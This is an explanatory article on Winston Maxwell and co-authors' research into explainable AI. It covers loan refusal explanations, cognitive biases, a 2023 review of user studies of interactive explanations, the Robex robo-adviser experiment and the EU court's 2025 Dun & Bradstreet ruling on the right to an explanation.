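# Winston Maxwell and co-authors on interactive explanations of AI decisions

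## From legal duties to explain AI decisions to the people who read the explanations, 2019 to 2022

Explainable AI (XAI) research develops methods and interfaces that give people reasons for an AI system's decisions or recommendations. Banks use AI systems to score loan applications, and doctors use them to support a diagnosis. Many of these systems are neural networks, which learn internal rules from data, and people can understand almost nothing of those rules by inspecting them. Some laws still require the organisation using the system to explain the outcome to the person it affects.

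A system shows a static explanation once, in a fixed form, and the user can only read it. An interactive explanation changes in content or form in response to what the user does. In April 2023, Astrid Bertrand, Tiphaine Viard, Rafik Belloum, James Eagan and the legal scholar Winston Maxwell published *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI*, a review of user studies of interactive explanations. Selective explanations let the user choose what to see, mutable ones let the user change something and watch the effect, and dialogic ones let the user hold an exchange with the system. Maxwell and Eagan had started by asking a more legal question about how much explanation a given situation calls for.

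### Two explanations of one loan refusal

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her current account. She applies for a loan and is rejected by a machine learning model that uses only age, income and account balance.

A feature-based explanation describes how facts about the case affected the output. Here it would be one line saying that her account balance is too low. Banks in the United States send longer explanations of this kind. Maxwell and Bertrand's slides, *Identifying the ‘right’ level of explainability*, include a sample in which the bank tells the applicant that she scored too few points and lists the reasons: insufficient bank references, type of occupation, insufficient credit experience, and the number of recent inquiries on her credit bureau report.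 She does not learn how many points she lost for each item, or whether one more bank reference would have been enough.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the output to change. With $14,000 in her account, the 32-year-old would have got her loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this form of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They based it on the "closest possible world", the smallest change that would produce the outcome the person wants. They conceded that the smallest change is not always the most useful one to know, and that several different counterfactuals may help more. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) illustrates the problem with an applicant who might have qualified by cutting her debt by $5,000 and raising her savings by half, or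 by finding a job that pays $500 more a week. Which is easier depends on her circumstances, so a bank that picks one for her may well pick the wrong one.

Even an accurate, well-chosen counterfactual is easy to misread. The 32-year-old may reason that if she raises her income to $55,000, she can save $5,000 a year and have the missing $10,000 at 34. But the bank's explanation applied to a 32-year-old earning $50,000. By the time she reapplies, her age and income will both have changed, and a complex model may treat the new combination quite differently. Her plan is safe only if the model is stable around the counterfactual, meaning that modest changes in the other facts do not change the decision.

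### Choosing how much to explain

Maxwell, a former partner at the law firm Hogan Lovells, came to the study of AI explanations from law. He has a law degree from Cornell and a doctorate in economics, and Internet Policy Review's page *Winston Maxwell* lists him as professor of law and technology at Télécom Paris, a French engineering school. He also coordinates the school's Operational AI Ethics programme. According to Télécom Paris, the programme works on applications such as credit scoring, facial recognition and the detection of money laundering.

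His co-authors come from other disciplines. Viard is an associate professor of AI and society, and Eagan is an associate professor at the same school. Belloum worked with the group on its 2022 and 2023 reviews. Bertrand trained as an engineer. According to Télécom Paris' *Astrid Bertrand*, she did her doctoral work inside the ACPR, which supervises French banks and insurers. From the start she wanted to know how the design of an explanation affects its users. Télécom Paris says Maxwell and Eagan jointly supervised her doctorate from 2020 to 2024. She is first author of both reviews, but their conclusions are the group's.

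Maxwell has remarked that regulators all want explainable algorithms, but that the questions to answer are "for whom and why?" In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, Beaudouin, Bloch and seven colleagues (2020), including Maxwell and Eagan, turned those questions into a three-step procedure. They had observed that the law often requires explanation in principle but doesn't define its form or level of detail, so someone has to choose.

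1. Describe the context. Who receives the explanation, with what expertise and how much time? What harm could the system do? Which laws and fundamental rights apply? Do the operators themselves need explanations, for instance to certify the system as safe?
2. Examine the technical tools. Post hoc tools explain a finished model from outside. Hybrid approaches combine machine learning with rules or expert knowledge, and can make the model itself easier to explain.
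3. Choose the explanation in view of its costs. The choice covers both global explanations, which describe how the whole system works, and local ones, which account for a single decision.

Most of the economic analysis is in the third step, where Beaudouin and colleagues count seven costs: designing the explanation, losing predictive accuracy, storing logs of decisions, exposing trade secrets, conflicting with other aims such as security, limiting the decision-maker's freedom in later cases, and slowing innovation. An explanation is worth requiring only where its total benefit to society exceeds these costs, and the best explanation is the one with the largest net benefit. The investigation of a fatal accident justifies far more explanation than a film recommendation does. The costs can be serious, as when banks give explainability as one reason for not adopting better systems for detecting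 criminal money, while the authorities seize less than 1% of criminal transfers.

The steps might apply to the 32-year-old as follows. She is a layperson with time to read. The harm is financial, and hidden discrimination may be behind it. In the United States, Regulation B requires the bank to give her the "principal reasons" for the refusal. If the bank's model is a small decision tree, staff can read those reasons directly from it. If it is a neural network, they need a post hoc tool such as LIME, which feeds the network many slightly altered versions of her application, records the answers, and fits a simple model that imitates the network for applications close to hers. Beaudouin and colleagues acknowledge that such a tool makes an educated guess, with no guarantee that its explanation matches what the network did.

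A counterfactual about income or savings is more useful to the applicant than one about the country she lives in, because she can act on it, although asking what would have happened to a male applicant can expose discrimination. Disclosing the source code would reveal a trade secret and explain almost nothing to her. Keeping a full log of the decision would help an auditor, but it costs money and is in tension with privacy law, which favours early deletion. Once the bank has told her that $14,000 is enough, it has more or less committed itself to the same rule for the next applicant. A reasonable outcome is a short letter with the main reasons and one counterfactual, and a more detailed file for the regulator.

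All of this concerns what the bank should send. Beaudouin and colleagues did not test whether the applicant understands the explanation or makes better decisions because of it. This is a problem for a cost-benefit method, because many of the benefits arise only if the reader interprets the explanation correctly. If the applicant keeps her faulty savings plan, the bank has borne the costs and met its duty, but part of the expected benefit never arises. Beaudouin and colleagues did write that letting users experiment with the inputs can help them trust and understand both the decision and the system, which is already an argument for interactive explanation. They also warned that users may place undue confidence in a system as it becomes more reliable.

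### What explanations do to the people who use them

Undue confidence matters most for a different reader, the loan officer who sees the model's recommendation and an explanation before deciding. The standard here is appropriate reliance, which means accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. People tend to do both, according to *Believing or doubting*, an article from CNIL, the French data protection authority.

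In their slides, Maxwell and Bertrand connected overreliance to automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's cue instead of searching for information oneself. They also linked it to law, because European rules on automated decisions depend partly on whether a human has intervened meaningfully, and an officer who approves whatever the screen shows has hardly done so. The remedies they listed, drawn from psychology, were to avoid overloading the officer with information, supply a counter-explanation, and have the officer reach an answer before seeing the machine's. For people who wrongly distrust good advice, they suggested, among other things, presenting the explanation as a conversation.

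Bertrand, Belloum, Eagan and Maxwell (2022), in *How cognitive biases affect XAI-Assisted decision-making*, went through the research systematically. They began with a corpus of 285 papers and kept 37 that revealed cognitive biases in XAI systems. Brand (2023), in *How Cognitive Biases Affect XAI-assisted Decision-making*, a summary by another of Maxwell's doctoral students, puts the number of biases at 53. The authors sorted them by how bias and explanation meet:

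- Biases shape the design of explanations. People expect an explanation to involve some communication, for example, so designers have reason to prefer interactive tools.
- Biases distort the user studies that evaluate explanations, because a participant's tastes and background knowledge affect the verdict.
- Explanations can weaken a bias. They can temper the inflated expectations that people bring to an algorithm before using it.
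- Explanations can strengthen a bias. Checking one properly is hard work, and users who skip the work may lean on the advice too much or too little.

The last two items are the main finding. An explanation can improve a loan officer's judgement or make it worse, which is uncomfortable for anyone who regards explanations as a safeguard in themselves. In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) tested several forms of explanation in a game and a simulated radiology task. The explanations did not reduce overreliance and sometimes increased it, though they did make people faster.

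The total of 53 depends partly on the reviewers' reading, because where a paper did not name a bias, they identified one themselves using existing taxonomies. The review also cannot be used to estimate how much worse a bank's officers will decide with an explanation than without one. Brand notes that the reviewers did not regard every bias as a defect. In many cases they preferred to speak of explanatory heuristics, the ordinary shortcuts by which people explain things to one another. Designers should counteract some of these and accommodate others, and the reviewers left it to future research to determine which.

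### Why an explanation might need to be a conversation

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) gives the fullest account of those ordinary habits. Tim Miller, a computer scientist then at the University of Melbourne, thought most XAI researchers relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to find out what people actually do.

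People's explanations are contrastive. Somebody who asks why P happened nearly always means why P happened rather than Q, though Q, which Miller calls the foil, often goes unspoken. A refused loan applicant might mean "why did you refuse me instead of accepting me?" or "why did you refuse me and accept my colleague?", and the two questions have different right answers. Miller and colleagues (2017) point out in *Explainable AI* that whoever knows the foil need only explain the difference between the two cases, and can do so without knowing every cause of the decision.

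People also don't expect an explanation to give the complete cause of an event. They select one or two causes from a list that may be endless. Adding irrelevant details can weaken the effect of the relevant ones. In one experiment that Miller describes, Tetlock and Boettger asked participants to predict a student's grades from the hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. When the researchers added irrelevant details about the student, the predictions became less extreme, apparently because participants assumed that the details mattered. A refusal letter that lists fifteen factors could likewise lead the reader to give too little weight to the account balance.

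Explanations are also social, in that the explainer adjusts them to what the listener already knows. Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight, and asked them to explain the assault to another person. Participants who believed that this person already knew about George's character talked about the circumstances of the fight, while those who believed the person knew the circumstances talked about his character.

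The theoretical case for interaction is that a system can learn about the reader from her questions. Someone writing a static letter has to guess which alternative outcome she has in mind, what she already knows and which cause will matter to her. Miller gives the example of a program that classifies pictures of spiders and insects. The user asks why it labelled a picture as a spider and not a beetle, and the program answers that the animal has eight legs. When the user asks how it knows, the program highlights the legs on the image. A user can also ask a question without words, by clicking on part of a picture. Miller concluded that in many situations an explanation will have to be interactive, if only because the listener may not accept the first one. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) likewise argues that explanations need to be interactive because explanation is social.

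This is still an argument by analogy. The experiments behind it mostly show how people explain things to other people, and don't by themselves establish that a machine imitating them will improve anyone's decisions. Miller found that the evaluation of EDGE, an interactive explanation system from the early 1990s, had been anecdotal. In *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2020) put interactive systems at the top of a five-level scale, but warned readers not to infer that a system with dialogue is better than one without. The argument is also in tension with the 2022 review. An explanation that names one plausible cause and fits what the listener already believes is pleasant to receive, but it may be just as persuasive when the advice is wrong.

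Miller's survey does describe one way to test understanding. The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton proposed ending an explanatory dialogue with a kind of examination, in which the explainer asks the listener new questions, because people can repeat an explanation without understanding it. The loan applicant could recite the $14,000 figure perfectly, but a question about her chances at 34, on $55,000 a year, would reveal her mistake. A static letter gives the bank no chance to ask that question.

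## The 2023 review of 48 user studies

In *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI*, Bertrand, Viard and colleagues (2023) asked whether interactive explanations help the people who use them. Most explanations of AI were still static, but interactive tools were becoming more common, and the researchers considered the evidence that interaction benefits users unclear.

They carried out a scoping review, in which researchers search the literature on a broad question, keep the studies that meet set conditions, and record what each one tested and found. The result shows which topics have been studied and which haven't. A meta-analysis goes further by combining the numbers from comparable experiments into a single estimate of the size of an effect. A scoping review usually doesn't do this, and it may include studies of very uneven quality.

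Bertrand and colleagues' review covers 48 empirical studies that evaluated an interactive explanation with human users. It excludes papers that only proposed an interface. Forty-eight is a fair number for such a narrow subject. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) identified 100 relevant articles after a search of eight databases for user studies of explainability in interactive systems more generally.

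### Selecting, changing and asking

Zhang and colleagues describe one scheme that classifies interaction by what the user does at the screen: instructing, conversing, manipulating or exploring. Bertrand and colleagues classified the interactive techniques specific to XAI, then grouped them by their role in the cognitive process of explanation, the thinking that takes a person from asking why something happened to an answer.

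Selective explanations help users pick out the few facts that matter, mutable ones help them imagine how things might have gone differently, and dialogic ones suit the social side of explaining. These three types closely resemble the habits Miller found in human explanation.

Zhang and colleagues list nine techniques from the review: clarify, arrange, filter/focus, reconfigure, simulate, compare, progress, answer and ask. Clarify and simulate were used most, in combination with compare, filter/focus and arrange. Clarify gives users information on demand, and designers often paired it with text. Tables worked particularly well for filtering and comparing. Charts and text were the most common components overall.

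The 32-year-old whose bank refused her a loan can serve as an example, though the review does not mention her. She had $4,000 in her account and needed $14,000.

With a selective explanation, the bank's website first shows her only that her balance is too low, then lets her choose what to see next. She can look up how her age and income counted, or hide the factors she can't change. She no longer has to read through fifteen factors to find the one she cares about, but she can choose only from what the bank has included.

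A mutable explanation gives her sliders. When she moves the balance to $14,000, the refusal changes to an acceptance. More usefully, she can test her actual plan of reapplying at 34 with an income of $55,000 and $14,000 saved. If the model would reject that applicant, she has found a flaw that a static letter would not have revealed. But she has to think of trying this. If she moves only the balance slider, she will be left with the same mistaken belief she would have had from the letter, and may well be more confident in it.

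With a dialogic explanation, she types a question, such as why the bank accepted a colleague who earns less than she does. A real bank could not discuss the colleague's account, so the system might describe an anonymous applicant with a lower income and a higher balance. She can then ask whether savings at another bank would count. Her questions show what she has misunderstood, so the system can correct it. But the system has to interpret each question correctly before it can answer, a problem that does not arise with a slider.

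These categories overlap in practice. A user who types "what if I had $14,000?" into the chat is both changing an input and having a conversation.

### What users said and what researchers measured

The review's subtitle promises "What Users Say", but some of its findings concern what users did. The difference matters for how to read them.

| Measure | Usual source of the data | Finding for interactive explanations |
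|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | Users' ratings | Higher |
| Human+AI team performance | Results on a task | Better |
| Time | Recorded duration | Longer |
| Cognitive load | Users' ratings of their effort | Conflicting |
| Overconfidence | Users' confidence or trust, compared with actual results | Conflicting |

Perceived usefulness is an opinion, and people can like a tool that doesn't improve their decisions. This finding is therefore encouraging for product designers but only weak evidence for regulators.

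Better human+AI team performance is the most important finding in the table, and also the hardest to interpret, because its meaning depends on what the team is compared with. An officer with an interactive explanation might outperform an officer with a static one, or an officer with no AI, but neither result would show that she outperforms the AI working alone.

The extra time is to be expected, since users need time to do something with an explanation, but it is still a burden. Beaudouin and colleagues, in their cost-benefit method, asked how much time the reader has but did not count that time among their seven costs of explanation. A few minutes of experimenting matter little to someone who receives one loan refusal, but they add up for an officer who handles forty applications a day.

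Researchers could get conflicting results on cognitive load because different kinds of interactivity may affect it differently. A user who opens only the line she needs has less to read, while a user with sliders has to devise her own experiments and remember the results. Interactivity could also raise or lower overconfidence, meaning confidence that exceeds accuracy. Experimenting with a model may expose its odd behaviour, or it may make the user feel she understands the model better than she does.

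Users' opinions of an AI can differ from their performance with it, even within a single experiment. In *Selective Explanations* (2023), participants judged reviews with an AI's help, and in two of the conditions they gave input that the system used to shape its explanations. Bertrand and colleagues use "selective" differently, to mean that the user chooses what to look at. Compared with a control group, participants who gave input rated the AI as more helpful and said they understood it better. They also worked somewhat more efficiently, but reported a heavier workload because giving input took effort.

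Their decisions did not become significantly more accurate (p = 0.09), and neither their reliance on the AI (p = 0.06) nor their overreliance (p = 0.06) changed significantly. All three p-values were just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The results are better described as inconclusive than as "no effect", although a reviewer who records them as "no effect" is following convention.

### Understanding an algorithm and deciding well

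Two earlier experiments seem to point in opposite directions. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019), Cheng, Wang and colleagues had 199 participants use different interfaces online to understand an algorithm that makes university admissions decisions. They compared interactive interfaces with static ones, and "white-box" explanations, which show the algorithm's inner workings, with "black-box" ones, which do not. The experiment was partly meant to support a "right to explanation", which brings it close to Maxwell's legal question. Participants understood the algorithm better with interactive explanations.

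That summary of the result comes from Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, who went on to test whether people also make better decisions. They used three tasks:

- Predict whether a defendant will break the terms of pretrial release, by missing a court date or getting arrested again. The data covered 40,551 defendants.
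- Predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, from data on 7,214 people.
- Read a short online biography and say whether its subject is a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor.

For each task they recruited 1,296 crowdworkers and divided them among six conditions. Participants first trained on a few examples and then judged 20 new cases. In the static version, colours marked the facts that pushed the AI's prediction one way or the other. In the interactive version of the two crime tasks, participants could also edit a defendant's details, such as age, race and prior arrests, and watch the prediction change. For the biographies, they could delete words. One group had interactive explanations during both training and the test, others had them only in training, and a control group had no help from the AI at any stage.

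Only half of the 20 cases resembled the AI's training data. For the pretrial task, for example, the training data covered only defendants aged 25 or over, and half of the defendants in the test cases were younger. Liu and colleagues expected people to be more useful on the unfamiliar cases, where the AI makes more mistakes.

| Accuracy on familiar cases | People alone | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% |
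| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% |

Interaction did not improve performance in any of the tasks. In the two crime tasks, no form of explanation led to better or worse decisions than any other, or than no help at all. In the profession task, seeing the AI's advice helped, but interactive explanations helped no more than static ones. On familiar cases, people working with the AI did significantly worse than the AI alone in every condition. On unfamiliar cases the gap was smaller, but they still never did significantly better than the AI. These null results carry some weight because Liu and colleagues chose a sample large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting even a small effect.

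Overreliance did not fall either. In the pretrial task, the group with interactive explanations throughout agreed with wrong predictions more than any other group, although not significantly more than the group with static explanations. On familiar cases, this group agreed with the AI significantly more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Participants in the interactive conditions also took about 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the others. Participants who had interactive explanations on screen were nonetheless more likely to call the AI's help useful in both crime tasks, but their ratings were not significantly higher in the profession task.

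To look for a reason, Liu and colleagues examined which three facts participants in the crime tasks said had most influenced their own predictions. In the pretrial task, people who had used interactive explanations named age and type of offence more often, and prior convictions less often. In the reoffending task, they named race and sex more often. The researchers concluded that interaction may reinforce human biases.

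This claim is tentative because this part of the study was exploratory and relied on what people said about their own reasoning. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that race was among the three facts that correlated most strongly with reoffending in that dataset, so naming it isn't necessarily a sign of prejudice. They suspected that people with interactive explanations were wrong more often when they overruled the AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The mechanism is still plausible, because an interface that lets users change a defendant's race as easily as his arrest record may invite them to think about race.

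In a smaller pilot, Liu and colleagues watched 15 people over Zoom as they used the tools and thought aloud. Participants either ignored the interactive console, which effectively left them with a static explanation, or played with it excessively. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." The researchers responded by adding a demonstration video and a reminder to use the console.

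These results don't really contradict those of Cheng and colleagues. In the admissions experiment, participants were trying to understand the algorithm, so the right answer was whatever the algorithm does. In the crime tasks, the right answer was what the defendant went on to do. Someone who understood the reoffending model perfectly and always followed it would be right 65.5% of the time on familiar cases. To do better, she would have to recognise which of its predictions are wrong, and for that she needs information about the defendant or the world that the model lacks. She can learn about the model from sliders, but she can't get that missing information from them.

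In a bank, the two experiments are relevant to different people. A refused applicant mainly needs to understand the model, because its behaviour is keeping her from getting the loan, so Cheng and colleagues' result is encouraging for her. The loan officer is supposed to catch the model's mistakes, and Liu and colleagues' result suggests that an interactive tool may not make the officer any better at it.

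### What researchers had rarely tested

Bertrand and colleagues named curiosity, learning and the perturbing of outcomes among the areas that researchers had underexplored.

Interactive explanations depend on the user's curiosity. The applicant finds the flaw in her savings plan only if she wonders about it and enters the right numbers. Researchers could not tell from average usefulness ratings whether a tool had made her wonder. They could instead record how many different things people try and whether they continue after getting the first answer.

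Liu and colleagues also tested learning, meaning what users retain once the explanation is gone. Some participants trained with interactive explanations and then judged the 20 cases without any help. In the two crime tasks, they did no better than people who had trained with static explanations or had never had any explanation. In the profession task, they did worse on familiar cases than people who still had the AI's advice in front of them. But participants saw only five or six training examples in a 12-minute session, so we can't tell from these results whether a loan officer who used the same tool every day for a year would learn much more from it or would gradually stop thinking for herself.

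Perturbing outcomes reverses the usual order of a mutable explanation. In the loan example, the applicant would set the result to "accepted" and ask what would have to change to get it. The answer would be a counterfactual explanation that she requests herself. If the tool also let her fix her age at 34 and rule out any rise in income, the answer would fit her circumstances, and the bank would not have to guess which change is easiest for her.

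### How much 48 studies can support

Bertrand and colleagues presented their work as a mapping of existing findings, and they pointed out both conflicts and gaps. A scoping review of this kind can't support the unqualified conclusion that interactive explanations improve performance.

Counting the studies for and against interaction can mislead. If interaction had no effect and each of 48 studies tested five separate measures at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about 12 significant results (48 × 5 × 0.05), roughly six of them in favour of interaction. If researchers are also more likely to publish successes than failures, those six would look like evidence that interaction works. Small studies can also miss real effects. An experiment with 20 people in each group would usually miss the kind of small effect that Liu and colleagues could have detected with 216, so its null result is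 much weaker evidence than theirs, but a count gives both equal weight.

The term "interactive explanation" also covers several different treatments. In Liu and colleagues' profession task, participants could delete words from a biography, a feature that is mutable in Bertrand and colleagues' terms. They could also adjust the number of highlighted words and search a table of word weights, which are both selective features. If the tool had improved decisions, nobody could have told which feature was responsible. Combining its results with those for chatbots and admissions sliders makes the average even harder to interpret, particularly when some researchers compare their tool with a static explanation and others with nothing.

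The review's finding on time probably holds despite these problems. The finding of higher perceived usefulness is credible as a tendency, though it did not appear clearly in the profession task. The claim about performance is the least reliable because it depends heavily on the task, the tool and the comparison. A bank that wants better loan decisions would have to test its tool with its own loan officers, against both a static version and the model alone.

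## A legal duty to explain, tested on buyers of life insurance

French life insurance (*assurance-vie*) is mainly a way to save. The client pays into a contract and divides the money between "euro funds", which protect the capital but offer limited returns, and riskier investments such as shares and bonds. Article L.522-5 of the French Insurance Code requires the seller to establish what the client needs, recommend a contract that fits those needs, and explain why it fits. The seller must also give objective product information that is clear, accurate and not misleading.

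Robo-advisers are online services that automatically recommend financial products based on a client's answers. They have to generate these reasons, which a human adviser could give in person. Télécom Paris notes that the reasons robo-advisers give are often generic or evasive, partly because good ones are hard to generate in real time and partly because the tools are becoming more complex.

In *Quel degré de contrôle*, slides for a March 2023 seminar, Bertrand interprets the article as having three aims. The explanation should help the client understand, help her calibrate her trust in the recommendation, and strengthen insurance distributors' responsibility. Researchers can test clients' understanding and trust by experiment, which Beaudouin and colleagues had not done in 2020. Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell set out to test whether clients benefited from the explanations that French law already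 required.

### What clients and supervisors wanted

*Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts* (Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell, 2023) begins with a qualitative study of what non-expert users and consumer protection regulators wanted from an explanation. The regulators thought mostly about risk. They considered the tools already too complex, even for the intermediaries who use them to make sales. They also thought feature-based explanations fit the legal duty to give reasons well.

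The users had more basic concerns. They wanted something they could understand, they lacked financial knowledge, and they did not feel very engaged. This suggests a problem with the legal formula, because a client who doesn't know what a euro fund is gains little from learning that her age increased her allocation to it.

### Robex, a robo-adviser that explains itself

The researchers then built Robex, a simplified robo-adviser. *Towards Informed Decision-making*, Bertrand's slides from 2022, describes a rule-based algorithm that drew on discussions with the ACPR, the French financial supervisor. The algorithm uses the amount to invest, the share of the client's wealth this represents, her goal, how long she will invest, her aversion to risk, her financial knowledge and experience, and her age. Each answer has a risk score, and the scores determine how risky a contract Robex recommends. Because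 the algorithm is this simple, the designers can read the reasons for a recommendation directly from the rules.

For the experiment, the researchers recruited 256 paid participants online and divided them into eight groups of 32. Half of the participants received a correct recommendation and half an incorrect one. Within each half, one group had no explanation, and the other three had one of these formats:

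- a static graph of how the client's characteristics related to the proposed contract;
- a mutable version of the graph;
- a conversational version, which the published paper calls "dialogic".

The flow chart in the 2023 slides shows descriptions and definitions alongside every recommendation, including those without an explanation. If the study followed this design, the control group also had some help, and the comparison mostly isolates the effect of explaining the link between the client and the contract, which is what article L.522-5 is about.

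Participants answered questions about their finances, saw a summary of their profile, and read the recommendation. They then decided whether it suited them and filled in a questionnaire.

| Measure | What participants had to do |
|---|---|
| Acceptance | Say whether Robex's proposal seemed suited to their situation |
| Understanding of the recommendation | Estimate its share of euro funds, rate its risk from 1 to 5, and say what is special about a euro fund |
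| Understanding of the explanation | Name the factor with the most weight, and say how their goal and their existing risky investments had affected the proposal |
| Trust | Respond to six statements, for example that Robex acts in their best interest |
| Engagement and mental effort | Respond to five statements about interest, curiosity and difficulty |

The incorrect recommendations matter most in this design because, if everyone had received good advice, an explanation that made people accept any recommendation would have looked like a success.

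Feature-based explanations did not improve understanding or appropriate reliance compared with no explanation. Dialogic explanations raised users' trust in the recommendations, sometimes to their detriment. Bertrand adds that participants understood incorrect recommendations less well than correct ones, but did not necessarily reject them. Education affected both how well people understood an incorrect recommendation and whether they accepted it.

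### How far the Robex result goes

Accounts of the study differ on how harmful the explanations were. According to the published abstract, they brought no improvement, and one format raised trust in a harmful way in some cases. Télécom Paris called the explanations "counterproductive" to the purpose of the regulation. A later report that Maxwell co-wrote cites the study as one in which people given explanations made more bad decisions. The abstract's claim is the most careful, and the other two accounts don't establish that explanations in general made clients worse off.

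The absence of improvement is also less certain than it sounds. Even if explanations raised the share of participants who rejected bad advice from half to three quarters, which would be a very large benefit, an experiment with 32 people in each group would detect the difference only a little more than half of the time. Some of the positive findings need similar caution, because the slides mark differences with p-values of up to 0.07, above the usual cut-off. Robex gives good reason to doubt that feature-based explanations help a lot, but it can't rule out a small benefit.

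The word "dialogic" has a weaker sense here than in the 2023 review. Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell describe it as "more textual", and neither the abstract nor the slides mention any way for participants to put their own questions to Robex. On this description, a client who misunderstood the term "euro fund" could read a friendly message about her contract but couldn't reveal her misunderstanding and have it corrected. The result therefore concerns the conversational style of an explanation and is only weak evidence about whether clients would benefit from a real exchange.

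This is a worrying finding about style, though. Bertrand suggested that participants found the conversational format familiar or treated Robex as human. If so, a company can gain trust by changing the presentation without improving its advice. The mutable graph tests interactivity, as the review defines it, more directly, and it did not make the explanations effective either.

In 2022 Bertrand had planned to test a "stimulating" explanation, meant to arouse curiosity, on 600 participants. It would start from what the client knew, point out a gap in her knowledge, and fill it with alternative contracts and a counterfactual explanation. The 2023 Robex experiment compared formats instead. The untested idea is promising because people who never wondered why Robex chose their contract might well ignore any graph, mutable or not.

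### The same question with real clients

Robex's participants had no money at stake. In *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*, Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi (2026) ran a randomised experiment with real customers on the website of a leading French robo-adviser, which they had agreed not to name. Over 105 days, 3,856 users signed 4,645 life insurance contracts. They saw an explanation before signing 2,291 of the contracts and no explanation before signing the other 2,354.

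The robo-adviser gave each client a risk score from 2 to 10. A client with a score of 2 would put 70% of her money in euro funds, and one with a score of 10 would put everything in shares. Clients in the explanation group also saw a bar chart covering their investment horizon, likely need to withdraw money, attitude to risk and financial capacity. Every client could then open a panel, compare other risk levels and choose a different one.

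Clients accepted the recommended level in 55.26% of cases with the explanation and 54.63% without it (p = 0.666). With this many contracts, the null result is fairly precise. A rough calculation that treats the contracts as independent puts the effect between a fall of 2 percentage points and a rise of 3.5. The explanation also had no reliable effect on how far clients moved from the recommended level or how often they opened the panel.

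Other factors were more strongly associated with acceptance. The odds of acceptance were about 37% higher on a phone than on a computer, and about 39% higher among first-time users than among returning ones. The researchers did not assign people to these groups, so neither figure shows cause and effect. Among clients who changed the recommendation, 1,645 chose more risk and 448 chose less. Many of those with a recommended score of 7, 8 or 9 chose 10. Boulu-Reshef and colleagues suspect that these clients had already decided to buy only shares. If so, an explanation of their score was unlikely to change their choice.

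Unlike Robex, this study involved real clients and real money, and its sample was far larger, but it answers a narrower question. The researchers did not test whether clients understood the recommendation or include deliberately bad recommendations, so a rise in acceptance would not have shown that clients were choosing better. If the explanation had led some clients to reject unsuitable advice and others to accept suitable advice, average acceptance might not have changed.

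The bar chart was also an odd way to explain why a contract suited a particular client, because it showed the typical client with the same score. A client with a score of 9 learned what people at that level tend to be like, but not which of her own answers had put her there.

The analysis covers only people who signed a contract, so it would miss any clients the chart deterred from signing. The two groups signed similar numbers of contracts, so a large effect of this kind is unlikely if the firm split its users evenly. The researchers suggest that comparisons with other clients may need interactive, personalised or narrative elements to work, but they didn't test any of these.

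### From insurance to data protection law

Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell thought their findings might matter beyond insurance, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may require similar feature-based explanations of other AI recommendations. They said this in June 2023, before the EU's highest court had ruled on what a GDPR explanation must contain.

A month later, Maxwell and the computer scientist Bruno Dumas proposed a way for regulators to use this kind of research. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), which they wrote for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), starts from the GDPR's requirement of "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The regulation doesn't define "meaningful". Maxwell and Dumas argue that once we know an explanation's purpose, audience and setting, the only way to tell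 whether it is meaningful is to study how it works on people.

They drew five purposes for explanations from European and French law: letting people contest a decision, giving them more power and information, controlling how well a system performs, evaluating individual results, and making public administration transparent. They also distinguished four audiences: data scientists, the human operators of a system, the people it affects, and regulators, judges or auditors. A company would work out which purposes apply to which audience, then test its explanations accordingly. For example, when a platform's software flags a post as terrorist content, the employee who reviews the alert needs the reasons for it quickly, while the person who wrote the post has more time but needs enough information to challenge its removal.

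Maxwell and Dumas say that regulators usually imagine themselves as the user and judge whether they find the information sufficient. They want regulators to take account of user tests instead, and the European Commission to issue guidelines on how to run the tests. A company that followed the guidelines could show it had made a serious effort, though a court could still reject the result.

Robex supports the case for testing but also shows how a test can go wrong. Maxwell and Dumas list satisfaction and trust among their measures, along with understanding and performance. A company that tested Robex only for trust would pick the conversational version, which sometimes misled people. Maxwell and Dumas also say that four or five users can sometimes be enough, but relying on so few would be risky here. Five users may reveal a confusing label, but they can't show whether an explanation makes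 clients more likely to accept bad advice.

The court ruling came on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman in Austria a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as too weak. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought she should receive, among other things, the mathematical formula and her score on each factor.

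In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a person subject to an automated decision has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to access, so neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed account of every step is enough. It must show which personal data the company used, and the company can't withhold it because the system is complex. Its main purpose is to let the person express their point of view and contest the decision. Maxwell and Dumas had argued in 2023 that the GDPR covers explanations of both how a system works and why it produced a particular result, and the judges took the same view.

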